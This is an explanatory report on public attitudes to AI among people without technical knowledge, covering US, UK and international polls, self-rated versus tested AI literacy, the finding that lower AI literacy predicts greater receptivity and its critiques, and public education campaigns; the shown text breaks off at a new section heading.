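# How people without technical knowledge see AI, and how ease of use affects their acceptance of it

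## Who the non-specialists are and how their views are measured

Most people who encounter artificial intelligence (AI) have no training in it. They encounter it as a chatbot, a voice assistant, a summary above their search results or a bank's decision on a loan application. Psychologists, political scientists and information systems researchers study what these people think of AI, whether they use it and how far they trust it. In 1989 Fred Davis set out the technology acceptance model, an influential idea in this research, which holds that people take up a technology when they believe it is useful and easy to use. AI has become very easy to use, since a chatbot needs only a typed sentence, but over the same years Americans have grown more uneasy about it.

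Non-specialists are people who do not consider themselves technically knowledgeable, whatever a test would show, so pollsters can identify them by asking. Pollsters seldom ask about technical knowledge in general, though the UK government's 2025/26 survey has people rate their own digital skills. The nearest common question is how much people feel they know about AI. In March 2026, interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned 1,397 US adults and asked them this. Fourteen percent said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything.

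Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports higher self-rated knowledge than Quinnipiac's poll, with 70% of Americans calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. The two results are closer than they look, because someone with a little knowledge would probably choose "somewhat knowledgeable" from Gallup's list and "just some" from Quinnipiac's, and 79% of Quinnipiac's respondents claimed at least that much. Non-specialists make up between a fifth and a little over half of US adults, depending on where one draws the line.

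Researchers and journalists often use people without a degree, people who rarely go online, or people who score badly on a test as stand-ins for non-specialists. Lacking a degree is only a rough sign of knowing little about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of adults without a four-year degree said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 9% of graduates, but 39% of those without a degree said they knew a good amount or a great deal, and 44% of graduates said they knew only some or hardly anything. Pollsters also choose odd cutoffs for internet use. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares people who are online almost constantly with everybody else, so its less connected group includes people who go online several times a day. The people the UK government calls digitally disengaged, whom it interviews by telephone, are a far narrower group. Tests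 count correct answers, and people who feel ignorant can still score well.

Two invented examples show who counts as a non-specialist. A retired teacher asks her kitchen voice assistant for the weather, the news and a timer every day. She has a degree, goes online daily and might do respectably on a quiz about AI, but she counts as a non-specialist because she says she knows nothing about it. An office worker who describes himself as good with technology and explains chatbots to his colleagues does not count as one, even though he fails a quiz about how AI works.

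That result may seem perverse, and the definition has the drawback of sorting people by confidence. Men in the Quinnipiac poll were likelier than women to claim a good amount of knowledge or more (49% against 41%), and we can't tell from the answers whether they knew more or only said so. But confidence is the right thing to sort by when asking why AI feels distant. The teacher's opinion of her own knowledge would plausibly do more than her quiz score to make her avoid a new tool. That opinion may also lead her to tell a pollster that she hadn't used AI in the past month, even if she had.

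### Attitude, use and acceptance

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mainly American and British research, distinguishes between what people think about something, how they feel about it and how they act. Studying AI in everyday life requires a similar distinction between attitude, use and acceptance. Attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of AI, use is actual dealings with it, and acceptance is willingness to use it or to let others use it on one's behalf.

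A person can have a favourable attitude to AI, accept it or use it without doing the other two. Suppose a doctor's surgery replaces its receptionist with an AI telephone line. One patient likes the idea, but she has had no reason to ring and would insist on a human for her own appointments. She has a favourable attitude but neither accepts the line nor uses it. Her neighbour dislikes the idea and has never rung either, but he accepts the line because he would put up with it to save twenty minutes on hold. A third patient uses the line every month because there is no other number, but she hates it and would refuse it if she could.

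Many people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI are still willing to use it, or already do. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned, yet 73% would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. Even if all the 27% who wanted no help were in the concerned half, about 23% of adults would be both mainly concerned and willing to accept some help. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools, so at least 28% or so had used them and expected more harm than good.

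### What a survey can and cannot show

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from the population, so nearly everyone has a chance of being selected, whereas an opt-in panel consists of people who signed up. Max Roser's comparison of polls for Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Opt-in panels are also less suited to studying views of AI, because people who are uneasy with technology are unlikely to join a website to fill in questionnaires. When its surveys were entirely online, Pew gave tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet. It now interviews some people by telephone.

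People selected at random for a survey can still decline to take part. For NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a British survey from late 2024, researchers invited 5,650 members of a randomly selected panel, and 3,513 took part.

Researchers can calculate the error due to chance in a probability sample. For a percentage near 50, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × *d* ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of respondents and *d*, the design effect, allows for the precision lost when pollsters weight the answers to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, which gives a margin of 3.5 points either way. For the 253 respondents who had not used AI in the past month, the same formula gives about eight points. Findings about small groups, including the least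 confident, are therefore much less precise than the headline figures. The formula covers only the error due to chance, and question wording can cause larger errors.

### The present climate in the United States

In November 2026 Roser set side by side five US surveys from that year, all with probability samples and all with different questions. In each of them more people were negative about AI than positive. Four of the five compare as follows, in percent of US adults:

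| Survey, 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55 | none | 34 |

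In the fifth survey, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in October, 17% of respondents called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

The positive column runs from 9% to 34%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in the answers people could choose. Pew and Gallup let people say "both equally", and a large share of respondents do. Quinnipiac's interviewers offered only more harm or more good, so a person who leaned slightly towards good had to say so. Pew's 9% also includes only people who are more excited than concerned, a much smaller group than everyone who is excited. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. Most of these people would land in the middle or on the concerned side in Pew's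 survey.

The meaning of the middle answer is less clear. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% chose "equal amounts of harm and good", and Gallup called them neutral. But people who expect both enormous benefits and enormous damage can give that answer, and so can people who have never thought about it. A list of feelings shows mixed views better. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 US adult citizens choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical. Still, the Quinnipiac figures show that removing the middle answer does not reverse the result.

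Pew has the longest record. In November 2021, 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the 2021 question began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later ones say "artificial intelligence (AI)". The timing suggests that the new wording did not cause the rise. In December 2022, with the new wording already in use, 38% were more concerned than excited, one point more than in 2021. The share jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023, with the wording unchanged, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

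That flat line does not show how concern has changed among younger adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, while it fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In the Quinnipiac poll, the generation born from 1997 on was the most likely to say they knew at least a good amount about AI, so being worried about AI is a poor sign that someone is a non-specialist.

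Whether Americans as a whole have become more hostile to AI over the past year depends on the survey question. The share expecting more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% at Gallup and from 44% to 55% at Quinnipiac, where the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Pew's figure moved by two points, hardly more than its 1.8-point margin of error. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in February or March and again in June or July, and found no detectable change in how many expected AI to be bad for the country.

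All these questions are about AI in general, so respondents answer with their own idea of what AI is. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, argue in ADR UK's *What do people really think about AI?* (2026) that general questions miss how differently people judge different uses. The NatCen survey, which the institute commissioned with the Alan Turing Institute, asked about one use at a time. Ninety-three percent of UK adults had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI being used in decisions about welfare eligibility. Acceptance also varied, with 67% open to using chatbots for search and recommendations and 53% for help with job applications.

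Surveys are weakest at showing causes. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were evenly divided about its impact on the country, 29% positive and 29% negative, while among people who had not used it in the past month, 9% were positive and 54% negative. These figures fit equally well with use improving people's opinion of AI and with people who already liked AI choosing to use it. Higher income may also lead to both more use and more favorable views. In the Quinnipiac poll, 62% of employed people in households with incomes above $200,000 used AI at work, against 11% in households below $50,000, and adults in the richer households were twice as likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their own lives (52% against 26%). Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps show whether their use or their opinion changed first. Even then, people's answers shift between interviews. The correlation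 between Annenberg's two rounds was 0.64 for AI's expected impact and 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position. To establish what causes what, researchers have to run an experiment that randomly assigns who uses a tool.

### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the 25 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025). Respondents in every country chose between being mainly concerned, mainly excited and equally both. Fifty percent of Americans were mainly concerned, a share that only Italy matched. In South Korea, 16% were mainly concerned, 22% mainly excited and 61% equally both. The median across the countries was 34% mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited, and the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country.

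In the United Kingdom, 39% were mainly concerned about AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons say products and services using AI make them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. The two British figures are compatible, since a person can be nervous about AI and equally excited about it.

Surveys that compare countries can misrepresent non-specialists, because some don't answer and others answer with little knowledge of AI. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, interviewers reached people by telephone in thirteen countries and face to face in ten. All the countries where at least 10% of people didn't say how they felt about AI's growing use were surveyed face to face, including India, where 26% didn't. Poushter and colleagues add that in several countries people who had less education or were online less were less likely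 to answer, so the published percentages leave out some non-specialists. In Indonesia, 43% had heard or read nothing at all about AI, but only 5% declined to say how its growing use made them feel. Interviewers had just read out a one-sentence description of AI, which was presumably all that more than a third of Indonesians had to go on.

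## Feeling informed about AI and being informed about it

Polls that ask people how much they know about AI measure how informed they feel, and researchers need a quiz to find out how informed they are. Many researchers call both self-rated and tested knowledge "AI literacy", so one study can correctly link AI literacy to enthusiasm for AI while another correctly links it to wariness.

*Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* measured both self-rated and tested knowledge of AI in 300 people in early 2024. They rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed with the statement "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence". The test had 31 multiple-choice questions, including one on what makes AI intelligent. The right answer to that question was that AI acts rationally to achieve a particular goal, and one of the wrong answers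 was that it has an artificial brain. People got about 41% of the questions right, where blind guessing would get 25%. The correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge was only 0.12 out of a possible 1.

Other studies point to an equally weak connection. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies of 2,765 German-speaking adults in total and found a correlation of 0.055 between people's self-ratings and their scores. Self-ratings therefore account for about 0.3% of the differences in scores. The 95% interval runs from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true correlation could be zero. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and Verí does not present the result as an estimate for the whole population.

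People both overestimate and underestimate their knowledge of AI. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the self-ratings of 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan with their test results. Teachers rated themselves on statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". One test question required them to choose which of four classroom tasks based on a video game called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied, and the correct answer was brainstorming new costume designs. Some groups of teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves and some judged themselves about right. One group with no training in AI scored low and rated itself low.

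Students in one country can know less about AI than those in another but feel more confident with it. For *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) tested 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US in December 2023. The German students scored highest, but the Americans were more confident in their AI ability. The German sample included more engineering students, which may explain the scores but not the Americans' confidence.

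Self-ratings seem to capture interest and confidence at least as much as knowledge. In the German smart-home survey, self-rated knowledge had a correlation of 0.61 with liking to try out new technology, five times its correlation with test scores. Men rated themselves higher than women did and also scored higher, but the gap in scores was smaller. So some of the gap between men and women in American polls probably comes from confidence. Test scores are associated with schooling. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), German-speaking adults with a degree averaged 31.0 on a 51-question test, and those without one averaged 26.9.

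Self-ratings and quiz scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether better-informed people like AI more. Suppose that the office worker described earlier, who rates his knowledge highly but fails the quiz, loves AI, and that the retired teacher, who says she knows nothing but passes, is wary of it. A pollster who sorts them by self-rating will report that the better informed are keener on AI, while a psychologist who sorts them by quiz score will report the reverse. Both reports will be accurate, and because the two measures barely correlate, the same thing can happen with thousands of people.

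Self-ratings of AI knowledge are easier to collect than test scores, and researchers use them far more often. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors, covers 76 studies that measured knowledge of AI. Doctors rated their own knowledge in 66 of them and took a test in the other ten.

### Seven studies of tested knowledge

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, published by Tully, Longoni and Appel in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025, mostly found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 301 members of an online panel, 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products,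 and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

Tully and colleagues wrote two tests. The first began as 47 questions based on teaching materials about AI, algorithms and digital life, which they cut to 25 after feedback from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. It includes questions on what training data is for, where a web service keeps files stored in "the cloud", and whether an algorithm's results can be biased against particular groups (they can, even with correct data). For the second, they had Claude and ChatGPT each write one question on each of 17 skills that earlier researchers had listed as the core of AI literacy, and kept the better question of each pair. In one, test-takers choose which of four things does not run on AI: self-driving cars, Google's search, chatbots or a basic calculator.

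Study 1 compared 27 countries and used neither test. It measured knowledge with the "talent" score in the Global AI Index, which the news company Tortoise Media calculates from AI job titles, online coding activity and coursework. It measured openness to AI with an online Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults from late 2021. Tully and colleagues averaged the shares of each country's respondents who agreed with four statements, including that AI products make their lives easier and that these products have more benefits than drawbacks. Agreement was lower in countries with higher talent scores. The coefficient on the logarithm of the talent score was −8.80, so doubling the score was associated with about six percentage points less agreement. After adjustment for life expectancy, schooling and income, the difference was just under four points.

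The other six studies compared individuals:

| Study | Participants | Questions in test | Measure of openness to AI | Change per extra right answer | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 | Would use a chatbot for writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 17 | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
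| 4 | 1,006 US adults from an online panel | 25 | Prefer a human or AI for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 members of the panel Prolific | 17 | Agree with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 25 | Prefer a human or AI for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 members of the panel Toluna | 17 | Prefer a human or AI for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks | |

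A minus sign means that people with higher scores were less open to AI. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the share of the variation in openness that the scores account for.

In Study 2, students read a page that ChatGPT had written about a recent war, then said how they would use such a tool for four assignments. Their options ranged from not using it to handing in its text unedited. Students with low scores were more likely to use the tool at all, and they would let it do more of the work.

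Study 3 was a harder test of the idea because it dealt with what people had done. Frequent users of AI scored lower, even though using AI might teach people about it. A general fondness for gadgets did not explain this, because high scorers were more willing to take up new technology.

In Study 5, people who scored lower were slightly more open to AI products, even though they feared AI more and thought it less able. Each extra right answer went with 0.04 points less agreement with the Ipsos statements, 0.09 points less fear that AI would, for example, turn against humans or make them obsolete, and 0.07 points more belief in its ability to do things like drive a car or compose a song. Two small follow-ups to Study 6 gave similar results. Low scorers thought giving the 26 tasks to AI was less ethical than high scorers did, and they did not think AI was more capable of doing them.

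In Study 7, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two lists of tasks and asked whether a human or AI should do each task. The lists covered the same lines of work, but only the tasks on the first seemed to need human qualities. The first list included inventing a fusion dish to represent a cultural heritage and counselling the dying, while the second included scaling up a recipe for a large party and analysing medical test results. People who scored low on AI literacy were more open than high scorers to AI for the tasks on the first list, but less open to it for those on the second.

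### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues explain their results by how AI looks to someone who doesn't know how it works. Most people would think that a person needs a sense of humour to predict whether others will find a joke funny. When a program does this, someone who knows little about AI may therefore suppose that it has a sense of humour too. Because they can't see how a machine could have one, its success looks like magic, and the awe they feel makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that the program compares the joke with patterns in earlier data doesn't suppose that it has a sense of humour. Appel told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Mirror World*, that understanding this "can strip away the emotional experience".

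The explanation predicts that the link should weaken for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as scaling up a recipe, because people aren't amazed when a machine does them. The link did weaken for such tasks in Studies 6 and 7, which is the best evidence for the explanation.

Tully and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Low scorers agreed more. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. In Study 4, each extra right answer went with 0.10 points less openness to AI, and the sense of magic accounted for an estimated 0.01 to 0.03 points of that, or roughly a tenth to a third. In Study 5, the estimated path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link, but that link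 was tiny.

A mediation analysis of survey data can't prove causation. Participants answered the questions on magic, awe and openness in one sitting, and nobody was assigned to feel more or less awe. People who already like AI may call it magical because they like it. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, and in Study 5 they would have agreed both that AI is magical and that its products make life easier. The statistics would look the same in all these cases. Random assignment in Study 7 showed that the kind of task matters, but it did not vary awe or knowledge.

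A supplementary study tested the effect of making AI seem more magical. In it, 1,032 Americans read about AI that composes music, described to one group as "enchanting and magical" and to the other as "practical and efficient." They then said how likely they were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. The magical description had no detectable effect on their willingness, or on the link between their test scores and their willingness. This was the most direct test of the theory and did not support it, though a paragraph of text may be too weak to inspire awe.

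### Objections to the studies

The effects are small. In Study 5, a person who got five more questions right, a big gap on a 17-question test, would be about 0.2 points less favourable on a seven-point scale. In Study 4, where the link was strongest, test scores accounted for a tenth of the differences between people. A result of this size may interest a company with millions of customers, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will want to use AI.

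The samples do not represent all non-specialists. Apart from the undergraduates, the people tested in Studies 2 to 7 came from opt-in online panels. The Study 4 sample matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, but it still left out people who would never join such a panel. The low scorers therefore know little about AI but are comfortable online, and many of them may think of themselves as good with technology. Tully and colleagues did not ask about this, and in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni says that they have no data on how much people thought they knew.

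The tests also measure more than knowledge of AI. The longer one has questions about American health privacy law, the security standard for payment cards and the safe storage of passwords. In Study 3, scores on the shorter test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. The link between test scores and use remained after adjusting for general knowledge, but the overlap makes it harder to say what kind of learning would change a person's score.

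The country comparison is weaker evidence than its coefficient suggests. An index of AI jobs and coding measures a country's specialists, and a country can have many AI engineers while its public knows little about AI. Even if the index did measure public knowledge, a pattern across countries does not necessarily hold among the people within them. Ipsos also interviewed people a year before ChatGPT came out, and its four statements measure attitude and trust more than willingness to use AI.

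Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the data from Study 3. Tully and colleagues had averaged people's use of five kinds of tool: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. About two-thirds of the participants had used a writing assistant in the previous six months, but only 22% to 35% had used each of the other kinds. Inouzhe Valdes confirmed the overall link and then analyzed writing assistants separately from the other tools.

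The link nearly disappeared for writing assistants. After adjustments for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy, the coefficient was −0.090, well within what chance could produce, compared with −0.377 for the other four tools. The model predicted that the share of people who hadn't used a writing assistant would rise only from 27% among very low scorers to 35% among very high scorers, while for the other tools it would rise from 50% to 82%. The difference was mainly in whether people had tried these tools at all. So low scorers had tried a wider range of less common products, which doesn't show that they were more open to AI in general.

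The result for writing assistants depends on what the model adjusts for. With the adjustments Tully and colleagues used, the coefficient was −0.290, which is unlikely to be due to chance, though the link for the other tools was still stronger, at −0.502. The change probably comes from adjusting for readiness to adopt technology. High scorers are readier to adopt it, and readier people use more AI, which hides part of the negative link unless the model adjusts for readiness. Inouzhe Valdes therefore doesn't claim that the link for writing assistants is zero. He also notes that he decided to split the tools after the data were public, and that his analysis covers only Study 3.

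Careless survey answers are a more mundane possible explanation. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading would fail the quiz and might also claim to have used a website designer and a meditation app. Inouzhe Valdes acknowledges that errors in reported use could bias the result if low scorers make more of them. Careless answers might distort the other studies too. On a scale from "definitely prefer the human" to "definitely prefer the AI algorithm", random clicks average out in the middle. Careless people will therefore look more open to AI than they are on tasks where attentive people prefer a human. Where attentive people lean towards AI, careless people will look less open, and the link will reverse as it did in Study 7. Tully and colleagues screened people with attention checks, and in Study 6 they removed those who admitted answering at random. Carelessness is therefore unlikely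 to explain everything, though such checks catch only the most obvious cases.

### Other tests of knowledge

In two other surveys, higher scores also went with more caution. In the German smart-home survey, people chose whether AI or humans, such as relatives or a care service, should process the data from sensors in their homes. People who scored two standard deviations higher on the test, roughly the distance from a low scorer to a high one, had 42% lower odds of preferring AI. Their probability of preferring it was about 11 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and the statistical model as a whole did not predict people's choices significantly better than one with no information about them. The second survey, which Verí describes, tested 800 internet users in Israel. Those who knew more about how to interpret AI's output, and about AI's place in society, trusted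 generative AI less.

In *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, Cheung and Ho (2026) found the opposite in Singapore. In spring 2023 they asked 1,002 adults to mark ten statements true or false, such as that drones deliver pizzas (true) and that drones can't deliver vaccines (false). People got fewer than four right on average, and those who got more right supported delivery drones more, with a correlation of 0.25. This fits Study 7, since delivering a parcel doesn't seem to need human qualities. The quiz's focus on drones rather than AI in general may also matter.

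However, knowledge no longer predicted support once Cheung and Ho took into account people's trust in scientists and the authorities and the benefits and risks they saw. Knowledge accounted for about 1% of the differences in support, while perceived benefits and trust in the authorities accounted for 12% each. More knowledgeable people were more supportive largely because they saw more benefits and had more trust in official and scientific sources. Like Tully and colleagues' mediation results, this finding comes from a single survey, so it can't show which of these came first.

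### Why people who feel informed like AI more

People who rate their knowledge of AI higher usually view it more favourably. Those who rated their AI skills higher on the questionnaire in *MAILS* (2023) had more positive attitudes towards AI. The researchers' explanation was that people who like AI deal with it more often and so become more competent, or at least think they have. Cheung and Ho cite one study in which people who thought they knew more about AI were more inclined to use it, and another in which such people were less put off by perceived threats.

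Participants in the design workshops in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) rated their own skill with ChatGPT at 4.03 out of 5 before the workshops and 4.19 afterwards. Their general attitude to AI became more favourable, rising from 3.23 to 3.59, but their trust in chatbots' information and advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92. Comparing the same people before and after can't show what caused these changes.

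In the German survey, self-rated knowledge did not predict whether people preferred AI to humans. When people chose between ordinary and personalised AI, those who rated their knowledge higher leaned towards the personalised version (an odds ratio of 1.60), and those who scored higher on the test leaned away from it (0.63). The results differ in direction, as one would expect, but either could be due to chance. Feeling informed also doesn't guarantee enthusiasm. Among Americans, young people are the most likely to claim knowledge of AI, but most of them are more concerned than excited about it.

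*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, calls the evidence on computer and AI literacy "nuanced" but links practical experience more firmly to positive attitudes. Studies of literacy may disagree partly because of how people rate their own literacy. If these ratings mostly reflect how often people use AI and how much they enjoy it, they are partly a measure of attitude, and their link with attitude tells us little about how knowledge affects attitudes.

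How informed people feel about AI depends partly on how they compare it with humans. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people felt they understood how a doctor reaches a medical decision better than how an algorithm does, but could explain neither well. Their sense of understanding the doctor was largely an illusion, and trying to explain the doctor's reasoning helped them see this. Feeling that they understood the doctor better still made them more reluctant to use the algorithm.

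This suggests one reason AI may seem opaque to non-specialists when other things they can't explain do not. The retired teacher can't say how her doctor tells a harmless mole from a dangerous one, but she has a lifetime's practice of guessing what other people think and no such practice with software. Cadario and colleagues found that a short explanation of how the algorithm worked made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. They assigned people at random to read the explanation or not, so their study is better evidence of a cause than any of the surveys above.

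### Campaigns that teach people about AI

Governments and companies that pay for public education about AI often hope to make people more willing to accept it. This hope rests on what researchers call the knowledge deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they don't know enough about it. Cheung and Ho tested this model against the view that people save mental effort by relying on shortcuts, such as whether they trust the source. Their results mostly favour shortcuts, though knowledge may have some influence on them.

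Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to explain AI may reduce its appeal. Their studies can't establish that, because they measured what people already knew instead of teaching them, and people who have learned about AI differ from people who haven't in many other ways. Tully and colleagues accept this and leave the effect of teaching to future research. If the coefficients in Study 5 were causal, a campaign that raised scores by two questions on the shorter test would lower people's openness by less than a tenth of a point, which would hardly be visible in an opinion poll. The studies do undermine the hope that facts about AI will by themselves win people over.

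The explanation in Cadario and colleagues' experiments made people more willing to use AI by making them feel they understood it. A campaign can produce that feeling without teaching people much. A video about how a chatbot "reads" the whole internet might leave viewers more confident but no better at noticing when the chatbot invents a fact. An organiser who then asked viewers only how well they understood AI would count the video as a success.

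Marketers could draw a more cynical conclusion and keep people ignorant. The abstract that Bocconi, Longoni's university, lists as forthcoming ends by suggesting that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". The journal's abstract omits this, but the article still suggests that companies might promote such an aura to customers who know little about AI. It adds that this is not an invitation to exploit them. Longoni said the same to the Capitol Forum, explaining that the findings describe what people do. Tully told the *Wall Street Journal* that consumers need "a basic level of literacy" to recognise when AI has important limitations.

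That is a reason to teach people about AI whether or not they like it more afterwards. Learning that an algorithm can be biased even with correct data, or that a fluent answer can be false, ought to make some people more cautious, as the Israeli results suggest. Organisers who want more acceptance would probably do better to show what a tool is useful for and have a trusted source say so, since support in Singapore was associated with perceived benefits and trust in scientists and the authorities.

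Non-specialists may need something different. The retired teacher lacks confidence more than knowledge, so a lecture on training data would do little for her. She might gain more from learning that the voice assistant she uses every morning is AI, and that she already knows how to use it.

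## Why AI feels distant

People who say AI feels distant may mean that they don't understand it, that it isn't for people like them, that it won't benefit them, or that they have no say in it. A person can believe one of these without the others. A programmer who knows how ranking algorithms work may have no say in whether employers use one to sort her job applications. A retired teacher who benefits from her voice assistant may still think of AI as something for younger people. A simpler tool might change the teacher's mind, but it wouldn't give the programmer a say.

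### "I don't understand it"

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a tracker survey that includes people whom online polls miss. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the survey's fourth wave, from July and August 2024, in which the polling company Savanta questioned 4,947 adults online and 200 digitally disengaged people by telephone. People qualified for the telephone sample if they said that at least three of five statements applied to them, such as that they don't tend to use email, find smartphones difficult or usually get help with the internet from family and friends. About half of the telephone sample were 75 or over.

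Awareness of AI in this group rose from 65% in the summer of 2022 to 85% two years later, but most of the new awareness was shallow. In 2024, 48% had heard of AI but couldn't explain it. Another 34% said they could explain it partly, which leaves about 3% who thought they could explain it in detail. Among people online, 96% had heard of AI and 71% thought they could explain it at least partly.

DSIT has since run a much larger survey, separate from its tracker and with different questions. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 30,698 people at randomly chosen UK addresses completed a questionnaire online or on paper (DSIT, 2026). Ninety-seven percent had heard of AI, but older people were much less likely to feel they knew much about it. The share who said they knew a lot or a fair amount was 84% among people aged 16 to 19, 48% among those aged 55 to 64, and 9% among those aged 85 or over.

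People can also fail to recognise where AI is used. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, by three Ipsos researchers (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), describes a public dialogue, in which ordinary people learn about a subject and discuss it at length before giving their views. Forty-five people from across the UK spent 13.5 hours in five online workshops over four weeks, listening to experts and talking in small groups about AI at home, in leisure, transport, education, healthcare and work. Most were surprised by how many everyday things contain AI. Some disputed that predictive text counted as AI and attributed it to general progress in technology.

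The same people mostly found smart speakers, map apps and robot vacuum cleaners easy to use, and didn't think they would need new skills to go on using them. A woman over 65 from the North West of England said, "The more you use it, the more you're going to get more confident." Yet they were unsure how companies develop AI and what data goes into it, and they wanted to know so that they could judge whether its decisions were fair.

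Interviews in a very different group gave a similar picture. *Between Trust and Risk* (Mallouhy, 2026) combined an online survey of 115 people, in English and Arabic, with fourteen face-to-face interviews of 20 to 30 minutes. Most survey respondents used AI tools daily or several times a week, but most called their understanding of AI basic or only somewhat adequate. Many people aged 35 to 44 rated theirs as basic even though they dealt with AI a lot at work. Interviewees usually described AI by what it did for them, as a helper or an assistant, and often realised only afterwards that a tool they used ran on AI. About 15% of the respondents worked in engineering or technology, so many of the others were probably non-specialists. They don't represent non-specialists in general, though, because Mallouhy recruited through social media and WhatsApp groups, about 79% had a degree, and three-quarters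 lived in the Middle East or Arab countries. If even these well-educated, frequent users don't feel that they understand AI well, people with less schooling probably won't come to understand it through use alone.

When people say they don't understand AI, they may mean that they don't know how to use it or that they don't know how it works. An easier tool can help with the first problem, but it does little about the second and may make it worse, because designers usually make a tool easier to use by hiding what goes on inside it.

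Confusing the two meanings can also produce contradictory findings. Seaman and colleagues' workshop participants were confident about using AI in daily life, but only 21% of the public were in a companion survey, reported in *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026). Seaman and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning of "skills". Workshop participants thought of getting a product to do what they wanted, while the survey also covered topics such as risks, ethics and privacy. The choice of participants may matter too, since people who find video calls difficult are unlikely to sign up for five online workshops.

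### "It isn't for people like me"

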